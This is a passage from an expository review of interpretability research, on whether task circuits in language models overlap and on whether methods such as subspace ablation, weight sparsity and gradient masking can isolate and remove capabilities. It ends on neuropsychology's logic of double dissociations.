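The circuits drawn from both heads and MLP blocks contain surprisingly many MLP blocks. Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, so only 4% of its components are MLP blocks, but its EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no heads.

This makes the necessity of these circuits hard to interpret. A matched control has to remove as many MLP blocks from outside the circuit as the circuit contains, but the addition circuit leaves only two MLP blocks outside it in Gemma 2 2B and none in Llama 3.2 3B. Any available control therefore removes fewer MLP blocks than the circuit does, so the average necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect how many blocks the circuit contains rather than which ones.

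The specificity gap doesn't use the random control, but it can be close to zero even when the circuits differ. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could not do the IOI task once every MLP block after the first was removed. If removing most of the MLP blocks also reduces these models to guessing, ablating any of the circuits does the maximum damage to every task, and the gap is close to zero whatever else the circuits contain.

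Ablating a neuron circuit removes much less of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits average 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the total, while ablating 24 of 26 MLP blocks disables 92% of the neurons. This difference in how much is removed probably explains some of the difference in specificity between the two kinds of circuit.

Li and Subramani's results at other sizes support this. When they enlarged the example circuits from 10% to 30% of neurons, the specificity gap shrank from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. When they shrank the circuits of heads and MLP blocks to 1% of components, the addition circuit became specific in most models. Han and colleagues ablated only 0.1% of neurons in much larger models and found an average loss of 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Size does not fully explain the results, though, because circuits of heads and MLP blocks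 had almost no gap in most cases even when the example circuits contained 5% of components.

### Components that only one task uses

If two circuits overlap, the components that carry a specific capacity could be among those they don't share. Li and Subramani tested this by dividing each pair of circuits into a shared core, a set found only in task A's circuit and a set found only in task B's, then ablating each set separately. For this experiment they kept only components that appeared in all 1,000 example circuits.

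Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found in only one task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For IOI, CopyColors and the logic task, it also did little more damage than ablating random components. Li and Subramani suggest that these components are either noise from the search method or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone.

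Addition was a clear exception. Ablating the components exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, though it still removed 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, every addition example used all 28 MLP blocks, while the example circuits for the other tasks used 17 to 22 on average. The components exclusive to addition therefore probably include MLP blocks that the other circuits omit, which may help explain why addition was more separable. This fits the experiments of Nepal and colleagues, in which removing a single layer ruined a model's arithmetic.

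### Seventeen shared components

Li and Subramani found that all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B contain the same 17 components (14 MLP blocks and 3 attention heads). To see what the heads do, they ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where the heads attended from the last token.

Head 4.10 directed 76% of its attention to the marker that begins every text and 10% to the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink because it directs most of its attention to a token that carries little information about the question. Head 15.18 directed 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. Much of that went to tokens that matter for the task, with 34% going to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI. Head 9.21 split its attention between the beginning of the text and the prompt, where it attended especially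 to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

A head can look specialised when it is studied on only one task. Head 15.18 attends to names in IOI sentences, so a researcher who examined only that task might conclude that it helps to choose between them. But the same head attends to digits when the task is addition. It probably finds the informative tokens in any prompt, although attention patterns alone don't establish a head's function. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, but they suggest that these may store facts or convert tokens into a form that later components can use.

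### Learned features

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using learned features from sparse autoencoders as the units. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features might yield circuits that are both stable and specific, because each is supposed to correspond to a single concept, while a neuron can respond to several unrelated ones.

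The feature circuits behaved much like the neuron circuits. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed on average 28.3% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating another task's did. The figure was 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, but most of that difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Reuse of heads and MLP blocks was at least 91% on every task. The clearest advantage of feature circuits was their smaller size. They averaged 226 units, about a tenth as many as neuron circuits, and ablating them did similar damage.

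The features that a task's examples share can leave out the ones the model needs to perform the task, as happened with IOI. Ablating the 256 features that most IOI examples shared left the model's accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated the top 10% of features for each sentence separately, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. A drop of 12 makes the name more than 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences.

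### Two searches for the same circuit

EAP-IG and RelP often rank the importance of components differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 between their scores on the same example. Li and Subramani measured how similar the resulting circuits were with the Jaccard index (intersection over union), the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 for circuits that share no units to 1 for identical circuits.

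Switching the search method altered the circuit more than switching the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. For two circuits with 70 components each, these overlaps correspond to 26 and 50 shared components.

The lack of specificity doesn't depend on the choice of method, since both methods produced small gaps for heads and MLP blocks and large gaps for neurons. But whether a particular head is included in the addition circuit may depend more on the use of EAP-IG than on how the model does addition.

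### Ten tasks with few connections in common

Hanna and colleagues began with a hypothesis from neuroscience. Mahowald and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal linguistic competence, the ability to produce correct language, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning and knowledge. The human language network supports formal competence, and other brain regions support much of functional competence. If language models were divided similarly, circuits for formal tasks would overlap strongly with one another and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks.

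To test this, Hanna and colleagues used five tasks of each kind:

- **Formal:** making verbs agree with their subjects, choosing the right pronoun for a gendered noun, using words such as "ever" only where grammar allows them, naming the category of a thing ("Roses are a type of"), and forming the plural of an invented word.
- **Functional:** IOI, tracking which object is in which box, recalling an object's colour from the prompt (Colored Objects), continuing a range of years, and matching countries with capitals.

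They used EAP-IG to score connections instead of components in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 contained, on average, 0.4% to 4.75% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

The median overlap between two circuits was 0.11 overall, 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. The formal tasks did not share a common set of connections, which contradicts the hypothesis that they rely on a unified language network. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by the similarity of their overlaps, the task about years joined the formal tasks and the task about categories joined the functional ones.

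An overlap of 0.11 is small, but it is more than chance would usually produce. Artificial circuits that resembled the real ones in size and structure but had random scores mostly overlapped with them by less than 0.02. Even the circuits for very similar tasks overlapped only partly. In Llama-3 8B, the circuits for three versions of the year task, about wars, prices and rising sequences of numbers, overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.43.

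The functional tasks were all posed in language, which could have added formal mechanisms to their circuits. Hanna and colleagues therefore rewrote them with as little language as possible, for example replacing the sentence about the war with "1842 < 18". In Llama-3 8B, the overlap with the formal tasks' circuits remained low but above zero, so the wording of the tasks does not explain the overlap.

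### Shared components with separate connections

Hanna and colleagues' low overlaps seem to conflict with Li and Subramani's high ones. Much of the explanation lies in what they counted. Consider two MLP blocks, M1 and M2, and two heads, H1 and H2, in circuits for tasks A and B:

- Task A: M1 → H1 → M2
- Task B: M1 → H2 → M2

The circuits for tasks A and B share two of their four components, M1 and M2, but none of their four connections, so their component overlap is 0.5 and their connection overlap is 0. Ablating A's components also breaks B, because B needs M1 and M2, whereas ablating only A's connections would leave B's connections intact.

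In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, every circuit included all MLP blocks, and 69% of the connections that all circuits shared ran from one MLP block to another. They call this an MLP backbone, and it runs through the whole depth of the model, so it is not just an early stage that prepares the input. Removing the backbone from the comparison cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

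The choice between components and connections does not explain all of the difference. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from whole components, and most pairs of these had low overlap too. Those circuits were much larger than Li and Subramani's, at around 25% of a model's components, so sharing MLP blocks raised their overlap less. For example, two circuits in Llama 3.2 3B that share all 28 MLP blocks and nothing else would have an overlap of 28/112, or 0.25, if each contained 70 components. If each contained 175, the overlap would be 28/322, or 0.09.

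In the Gemma models, the high overlap is almost guaranteed. Two circuits that each consist of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 22, for an overlap of 0.85 or more. Li and Subramani found that two EAP-IG circuits shared, on average, 83% and 88% of their combined components in the two Gemma models, but 45–49% in the Llama and Qwen models. The average of 0.56 would probably have been lower with fewer small models in the sample.

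### Running one task's circuit on another task

Overlap treats all connections in a circuit as equally important, so Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness. They ablated everything outside the circuit for task A, ran the model on task B and normalised the score as in ordinary faithfulness.

The formal and functional tasks separated more clearly on this measure. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between a formal task and a functional one, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the tasks were grouped by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional tasks. The separation was stronger when Hanna and colleagues built the circuits from whole components or from single dimensions of a component's output.

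These values are still low. At the median of 0.11, a formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. Cross-task faithfulness also tends to be higher for large circuits, and it can rise when a circuit omits components that work against the answer. Hanna and colleagues conclude that models contain a loose collection of formal mechanisms, and that several combinations of them may solve the same task. They note that this counts against strictly separate modules, since a module would have to be both necessary and sufficient for its task.

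Cross-task faithfulness does not show which tasks an ablation would spare. In the example with M1 and M2, task A's circuit lacks H2 and so cannot perform task B, which makes its cross-task faithfulness 0. Ablating that circuit would still destroy task B. Hanna and colleagues found a real difference between formal and functional circuits, but this doesn't imply that ablation could remove one kind of ability and keep the other.

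### A shared algorithm or general machinery

Li and Subramani review three earlier studies of circuit overlap and say that all three took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that GPT-2 Medium largely reuses its IOI circuit for the Colored Objects task, with 78% of the attention heads in common. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found a shared sub-circuit for related tasks that involve continuing a sequence. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found that similar string-editing operations have overlapping circuits, which they could combine to represent more complex operations.

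That interpretation is plausible for IOI and Colored Objects, since both tasks require the model to pick one of several items mentioned in the prompt. But the shared components could also be general machinery that every task needs. Studying two related tasks can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict overlap. Including unrelated tasks could, since a shared algorithm should produce more overlap between similar tasks than between dissimilar ones, while general machinery should appear in every task's circuit.

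Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and the science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. Ablating the shared core hurt performance on nearly every task. Together with the 14 shared MLP blocks and the MLP backbone, these results are good evidence that much of the overlap comes from general-purpose components.

General machinery doesn't explain all of the overlap, though. Hanna and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.27 among IOI, Colored Objects and the box-tracking task, more than twice the median for all tasks. These three tasks still overlapped most after the team removed the backbone. The 78% overlap that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported covers only attention heads, so MLP blocks cannot account for it, but some of those heads may be as general as the three in Llama 3.2 3B.

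Similar tasks may also share a narrower function than the one a researcher means to study. Under RelP, the circuits for CopyColors and the ARC questions overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86. Answering a science question requires knowledge that finding a colour in the prompt does not, but both tasks end with choosing a lettered option. The shared components may do only that last step. If so, ablating them would disable multiple-choice answering, which a researcher might mistake for a loss of scientific knowledge.

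Two tasks can also share a component without sharing any computation in it. A model represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so one MLP block may contain neurons or features that serve different tasks. The neuron circuits fit this explanation, since overlap between tasks was at most 0.19, except for the two ARC sets, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. But these circuits cover only about 4% of the neurons that score highly on a typical example, so the rest might overlap more.

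Li and Subramani add that reuse may help a model generalise to new tasks, because the model applies the same retrieval operations in many contexts. In that case, there would be no reason to expect a separate circuit for each task. If tasks merely share space in the same MLP blocks, a researcher could spare the other tasks by ablating smaller units. But smaller units would not help if the tasks depend on the same operation, because removing it for one task would remove it for all of them.

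## Can finer units, or training for separation, make a function removable?

Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were more specific than their circuits of heads and MLP blocks, but ablating them still harmed other tasks. Single neurons may be the wrong unit if the model's computations don't line up with them. Some researchers therefore look for better units inside ordinary models, while others change the training so that a capacity ends up where they can delete it.

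### Two tasks in the same neurons

Suppose two neurons serve two tasks. Task A's signal is a, task B's signal is b, and the neurons output a + b and a − b. Zeroing either neuron damages both tasks, because the remaining neuron outputs only a mixture of the two signals. But the average of the two outputs is a, and subtracting it from each neuron leaves b and −b, which removes task A's signal and keeps all of task B's. This ablation deletes a direction in activation space instead of a neuron.

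Superposition makes the problem harder, because when there are more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles. If a third task shares the same two neurons, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, deleting the first direction shortens each of the other two signals by 13%. It also leaves them on a single line, pointing opposite ways, so they cancel out when they are equally strong. A better choice of axes undoes the mixing in the first example, but no choice of axes can put three directions at right angles in two dimensions.

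### Three kinds of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that a network can have separable functions even if none of its neurons is specialised. To look for them, they multiply a layer's activation vector h by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first block should carry what task A needs, the second what task B needs, and the third everything else. They define three kinds of modularity by what Q may do:

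- **Unit-level:** Q only reorders the coordinates, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** Q may also rotate the space, so each block is a subspace at right angles to the others.
- **Linear:** Q may be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. The subspaces may then lie at an angle to each other.

Each kind includes the one before it. The two tasks in the first example above are modular in the orthogonal sense but not at the level of units.

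To learn Q for a pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues record the network's activations on both and train Q together with two simple readouts. One readout has to produce task A's answers from z_A alone, and the other has to produce task B's answers from z_B alone. They then run the network on new trials. At every step they apply Q, set one block to zero, convert the result back with the inverse of Q and let the network continue. They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

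DDI = max( min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0 )

Here s_A and s_B are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing, and c_A and c_B are the drops when the other task's block is missing. The index is positive only if both intended drops exceed both unintended ones.

This test used recurrent networks with 256 units, not transformers. A recurrent network updates a single activation vector step by step as input arrives. One kind receives noisy signals about motion and colour, and a cue tells it which of the two to report. The table gives average accuracy over ten networks of this kind, with a linear Q.

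| Ablated block | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.28. Guessing gives 50% because there are two possible answers, so ablating the motion block removes nearly all of the network's ability to judge motion, while lowering its colour accuracy by less than four points. That comes closer to isolating a function than any of the circuit ablations in language models described so far. Reordering or rotating the coordinates produced an index near zero in these networks.

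The other networks learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues chose two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with tanh units, the index was 0.00 when they assigned units to tasks by how much each unit's activity varied on them. Searching for a better assignment raised it to 0.08, a rotation to 0.37 and a general linear map to 0.47. In networks with softplus units, the units were already specialised, and the unit-level index was 0.59. A small change in architecture can therefore determine whether ablating neurons separates two functions.

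### Does a fitted subspace count as a discovered function?

A flexible enough map might separate any two tasks, in which case the index would reflect the fitting procedure more than the network. The fitting procedure favours separation. Every 100 rounds of training, Saha and colleagues scored the current Q with a stand-in for the index and kept the best version. The 0.47 is the highest value across all the settings they tried.

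Their controls make it unlikely that the fitting alone produced the result. In the motion and colour networks, learned maps reached an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. As expected, the method also failed to separate comparing two stimuli from comparing them after a delay, since the second task includes the first. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for this pair was 0.05 in the softplus networks and 0.00 in the tanh networks. By the same logic, no choice of subspace should cleanly separate recalling that Dallas is in Texas from reasoning that needs this fact.

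So the fitted subspaces reflect something in the network, but the researchers chose which two tasks to separate. The fit shows that some map can separate these tasks, but not whether other maps would do so equally well. It also doesn't show whether removing either block would harm the other nine tasks. Saha and colleagues leave separating more than two functions to future work. The motion block also lacks some of what the network needs to judge motion, since ablating everything outside the two blocks lowered scores on both tasks by about 15 points. These results are good evidence that two functions are separable, but much weaker evidence that the network has a motion module.

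For language models the evidence is weaker still. Saha and colleagues did not ablate anything in the language models, although they write in the abstract that syntax and semantics dissociate under subspace ablation. They averaged activations from GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models over the words of each sentence, then learned one subspace in which paraphrases lie close together and another in which sentences with the same grammatical template do. They then tested whether each subspace could find a sentence's true match among 70 decoys of the other kind. In Pythia 410M, the grammar subspace's relative advantage at finding the grammatical match was 0.33 when Q could only reorder neurons, 0.85 when it could rotate and 0.94 when it could be any linear map. An advantage of 0.94 means that the meaning subspace found the grammatical match only 6% as often as the grammar subspace did.

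This shows that a linear map can sort information about grammar from information about meaning, but not that the model uses them separately. In the motion and colour networks, for instance, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal well (R² = 0.77), but deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Saha and colleagues propose behavioural tests of the vision and language subspaces as a next step.

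### Fewer connections

Researchers can also train a model to keep its parts separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in 1,000 weights were nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't read from or write to many places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

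They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The units were single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single reads from and writes to the residual stream. For each task they deleted as many units as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. Deleting a unit meant fixing its activation at its mean over the training data. On average, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

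The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues report that ablating a circuit's units, while leaving the rest of the model running, severely harms the task, which supports the dependence claim. Their main text reports no test of how the ablation affects other tasks, so the isolation claim remains open. Small circuits are a reason for optimism, since Li and Subramani found that specificity fell as their neuron circuits grew. But the four central parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other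 32 may serve other behaviour, which removing the parts would harm. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across units that also do other work, though less than in ordinary models.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), concludes that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But such a weight isn't necessarily specific to one task, because it can take part in many circuits.

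A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They used this link to steer the ordinary model, not to remove a capacity from it.

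### Choosing where knowledge goes

Training determines where each function ends up in a weight-sparse model, whereas gradient routing lets the researcher choose. A model learns by adjusting its weights according to gradients, computed backwards from its prediction errors. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply these gradients by masks that depend on the training text. A mask of 0 blocks the gradient at some point in the network and a mask of 1 lets it through, so chosen text can update only a chosen region. The masks don't change the forward computation. After training, the researchers delete the region.

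They first tried gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When they labelled every such story, leaving the stories out of the training data was the most robust method. When they labelled only some, gradient routing removed more than leaving out the labelled stories did, but the model performed worse on other stories.

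The advantage with partial labels comes from an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region has learned something from labelled text, it also becomes active on similar unlabelled text and reduces the model's errors there, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, but that dimension also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

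Their largest language model had 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted these neurons, trained the model briefly on general web text to repair the damage, and then retrained it on two examples of the biology text they wanted it to unlearn. The table shows how far the loss rose above its original level.

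| Test text | Right after deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deletion alone fails the specificity test because it damaged performance on general text more than on biology. A rise of 1.939 in loss means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell to about a seventh of its original value. The rest of the model had probably come to rely on the 80 deleted neurons in each layer for much more than virology. General text was less damaged than biology only after 32 steps of repair, so that result reflects deletion and further training together. The damage left after retraining was modest, since a rise of 0.182 lowers the typical probability by 17%.

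### Training the model to run without the part

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this weakness with a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserve one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for the knowledge they want to remove, and treat three kinds of training text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the target subject runs through the whole model but updates only the reserved part.
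- Some of the text that clearly doesn't belong to it runs through the model with the reserved part set to zero.
- All other text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

The second rule matters because the final ablation also sets the reserved part to zero. Unlike an ordinary model, this one has already learned to predict ordinary text with those zeros in place.

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. To measure the damage, they trained ordinary models of several sizes and fitted the curve ℓ = αC^(−β), which relates loss ℓ to computation C. They used the curve to convert any loss into the computation an ordinary model needs to reach it, so a penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model would do as well with 1% of the full training. They compared the method with two filters on the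 training data, a weak one that left out biology articles and a strict one that also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking, after ablation | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative values arise because the filtered models used the saved computation on other text. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, with a 5% penalty on general knowledge. The 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and earth science is large, but some penalty there is probably unavoidable. Even the weak filter, which left all medical articles in, had a 7% penalty, since a model without biology knowledge predicts medical text less well.

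These figures describe the finished model, however, and the ablation caused only part of the loss. The model's penalty on biology was already 85% before Shilov and colleagues deleted anything, because the masks had kept it from learning most of the subject. The ablation then reduced its biology performance from the equivalent of 15% of normal training to 1%.

A looser version, in which biology text could also update the embeddings and the MLP output weights, gives a better test. Ablation raised its penalty on biology from 30% to 88%. Before ablation, it came within 3% of the ordinary model on neighbouring fields and was slightly better on general knowledge. Ablation therefore removed a capacity the model had, though not all of it.

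There is encouraging evidence that knowledge stays where researchers put it. In a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest of these is tiny. All the results are also measured as loss on text, so they show how badly a model predicts biology articles but not which biology questions it can still answer.

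*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the method to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts. General text can't use those experts, so the original experts learn to work without them and should lose any hazardous knowledge they held. The attention heads, the embeddings and the MLP blocks that process every token stay frozen, so hazardous knowledge stored there may remain after the removable experts are deleted.

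### Whether the capacity comes back

A capacity that ablation removes from a model's output can still be easy to recover through further training. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) examines models trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations in text. After researchers removed the neurons that carried certain concepts and resumed training, the models regained their performance, and the remaining neurons came to represent a blend of their old concepts and the removed ones. Cloud and colleagues, citing this work, suggest that removed concepts return quickly because it is hard to identify exactly the right part of a trained network to remove, and any part left behind helps the model relearn.

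Some abilities are harder to recover. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers, its score remained far below the original even after retraining on mathematics problems. But layers contain much more than one concept, and a model with a quarter fewer layers also has less capacity to relearn.

To measure relearning, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from models, then trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model that had never had it removed. They compared this with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on the unwanted subject.

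| Removal method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Gradient masking with ablation | 92 million |

The RMU model recovered after seeing a tenth as many biology tokens as the original training data contained (about 137 million), so most of its knowledge was still there. The model trained with masking needed as many tokens as a model that had never read a biology article or anything from the neighbouring fields. It resisted relearning partly because it was a slightly worse model overall. It needed about as many tokens as a weakly filtered model with the same loss on general knowledge, and its biology loss fell faster at first. Shilov and colleagues infer that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

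Someone can also recover a removed function without retraining the model, by putting the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to offer no more protection against this than data filtering does. Merullo and colleagues' edited model likewise still answered well when the source text was in the prompt.

### Locating a fact and changing it

Researchers who search for circuits assume that finding where a model stores something shows them where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tests this assumption on single facts. It uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching, for localisation. Researchers corrupt the name in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restore the original activations one place at a time and record which places bring back the right answer. For editing, it uses methods including ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite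 the weights of chosen MLP blocks so that the model gives a different answer.

The success of an edit was "essentially unrelated" to where causal tracing had located the fact, although edits should work best there if that is where the model stores it. Edits in early and middle layers worked well even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere. The result held across localisation methods, editing methods, models and datasets.

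*Does Localization Inform Editing?* still treats causal tracing as a reasonable method that has given insight into how models store facts. The two results are compatible because an edit can work without erasing anything. A block in layer 5 can write a new answer into the residual stream, and later layers will use it whether or not the old fact is still stored in layer 15. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was in the edited layer.

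Ablation has to do more than editing, since one surviving copy of a fact is enough to produce the old answer. An accurate map of where the fact is stored would therefore matter more for deletion than for editing, but tracing the fact on one prompt may miss other places that hold it. Gradient masking doesn't need such a map, because its users choose where to put the knowledge before the model learns anything. The difficulty is keeping that knowledge out of the rest of the model.

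## What does a double dissociation show?

Saha and colleagues base their case for separate motion and colour functions on a double dissociation, and Fartale and colleagues do the same for recall and reasoning. The test comes from neuropsychology, where researchers have long disagreed about what it proves.

### From patients to modules

In 1825 the French physician Bouillaud proposed that two activities are functionally separate if injury can disrupt either one without the other. Teuber gave the idea its modern form in 1955, when he argued that only a double dissociation can establish that a function is specific. Medler et al. (2005) recount the classic example. Broca's patients, who had damage at the back of the left frontal lobe, understood speech fairly well but could not speak. Wernicke's patients, who had damage at the back of the temporal lobe, could speak but understood little.

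Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a more precise example, from reading. A patient known as KT read every regular word and every invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". Another patient, WB, read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. The natural explanation is that the brain has one module that looks up whole words and another that applies rules for turning letters into sounds, and that each patient lost a different one. Shallice's 1988 book on neuropsychological method and other work of that period raised the hope that researchers could work out the structure of the mind from enough such pairs.

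The inference from a double dissociation to separate functions requires what Farah (1994) named the locality assumption. Under this assumption, the mind consists of modules that can be isolated from each other, and damage to one leaves the others working as before. Transformers often violate the second half, because self-repair changes what later components do after an ablation.

### Why a single dissociation is weak

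If damage impairs task A and spares task B, the reason may be that A is harder. Suppose both tasks use the same resource, and A needs 80% of the normal amount while B needs only 40%. An ablation that leaves 60% makes the model fail A and pass B, although no part of the model serves A alone. This could also be why removing Qwen's layer 23 ruined its performance on mathematics and mostly spared its performance on trivia.

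Training can also make some items more fragile than others within a single mechanism. Bullinaria partly trained a small network to convert spelling into sound, then tracked its error on the word "tint" while training it further on one other word at a time. Training on "dint" lowered the error, training on "pint" raised it, and training on "comb" hardly changed it. Regular words reinforce each other in this way, so a network learns them more firmly. Damage to such a network therefore affects irregular words first, as KT's injury did, even though the network has no separate store for them. Similarly, after Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2, the model lost far more of its rare facts than of its common ones.

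### What a crossed pattern rules out

Difficulty alone cannot explain a double dissociation. If task A needs more of a shared resource than task B does, losing some of that resource cannot make the model fail B and pass A. More generally, suppose the score on each task depends only on how much of the resource an ablation leaves, and that more of it never lowers either score. In a double dissociation, ablation 1 leaves the model worse at A than ablation 2 does, and ablation 2 leaves it worse at B than ablation 1 does. The first result implies that ablation 1 leaves less of the resource, and the second implies that ablation 2 does, which is a contradiction.

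1. A(r₁) < A(r₂), so r₁ < r₂.
2. B(r₂) < B(r₁), so r₂ < r₁.
3. These contradict each other, so no single shared resource produced the scores.

The proof compares the two ablations on one task at a time. Comparing the two tasks within each ablation is a common mistake, and it can make one resource look like two. Consider these scores:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| After ablation 1 | 90% | 70% |
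| After ablation 2 | 20% | 50% |

After ablation 1 the model is better at A than at B. After ablation 2 it is better at B than at A, but worse at both tasks than it was after ablation 1. A single resource can explain these apparently opposite dissociations if A's score drops steeply as the resource shrinks and B's drops gently. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact, and Shallice warned against inferring modules from it.

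The proof also assumes that losing the resource never helps, which isn't always true of transformers. Ablating a negative name mover can raise GPT-2 Small's score on the IOI task. If a component hurt one task and helped another, different amounts of damage to it could push the two scores in opposite directions, and a researcher might mistake this for evidence of two resources.

In 1988 Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stronger pattern, the reversed association, that deals with this problem. It requires one comparison in which the two scores move in opposite directions and another in which they move together. Suppose an intact model scores 90% on both tasks, ablation 1 leaves 40% on A and 80% on B, and ablation 2 leaves 80% on A and 40% on B. Between the intact model and ablation 1 both scores fall, so a single resource would have to help both tasks. Between ablation 1 and ablation 2 the score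 on A rises and the score on B falls, so the same resource would have to help one task and hurt the other. A single resource therefore can't explain all three pairs of scores, even if losing it helps one of the tasks.

When Dunn and Kirsner (2003) returned to the question in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, Kadlec and van Rooij recommended the 1988 framework to resolve a muddled debate. They stress that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes, which is a weaker conclusion than two modules because both tasks may use both processes.

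### Two parts that both tasks use

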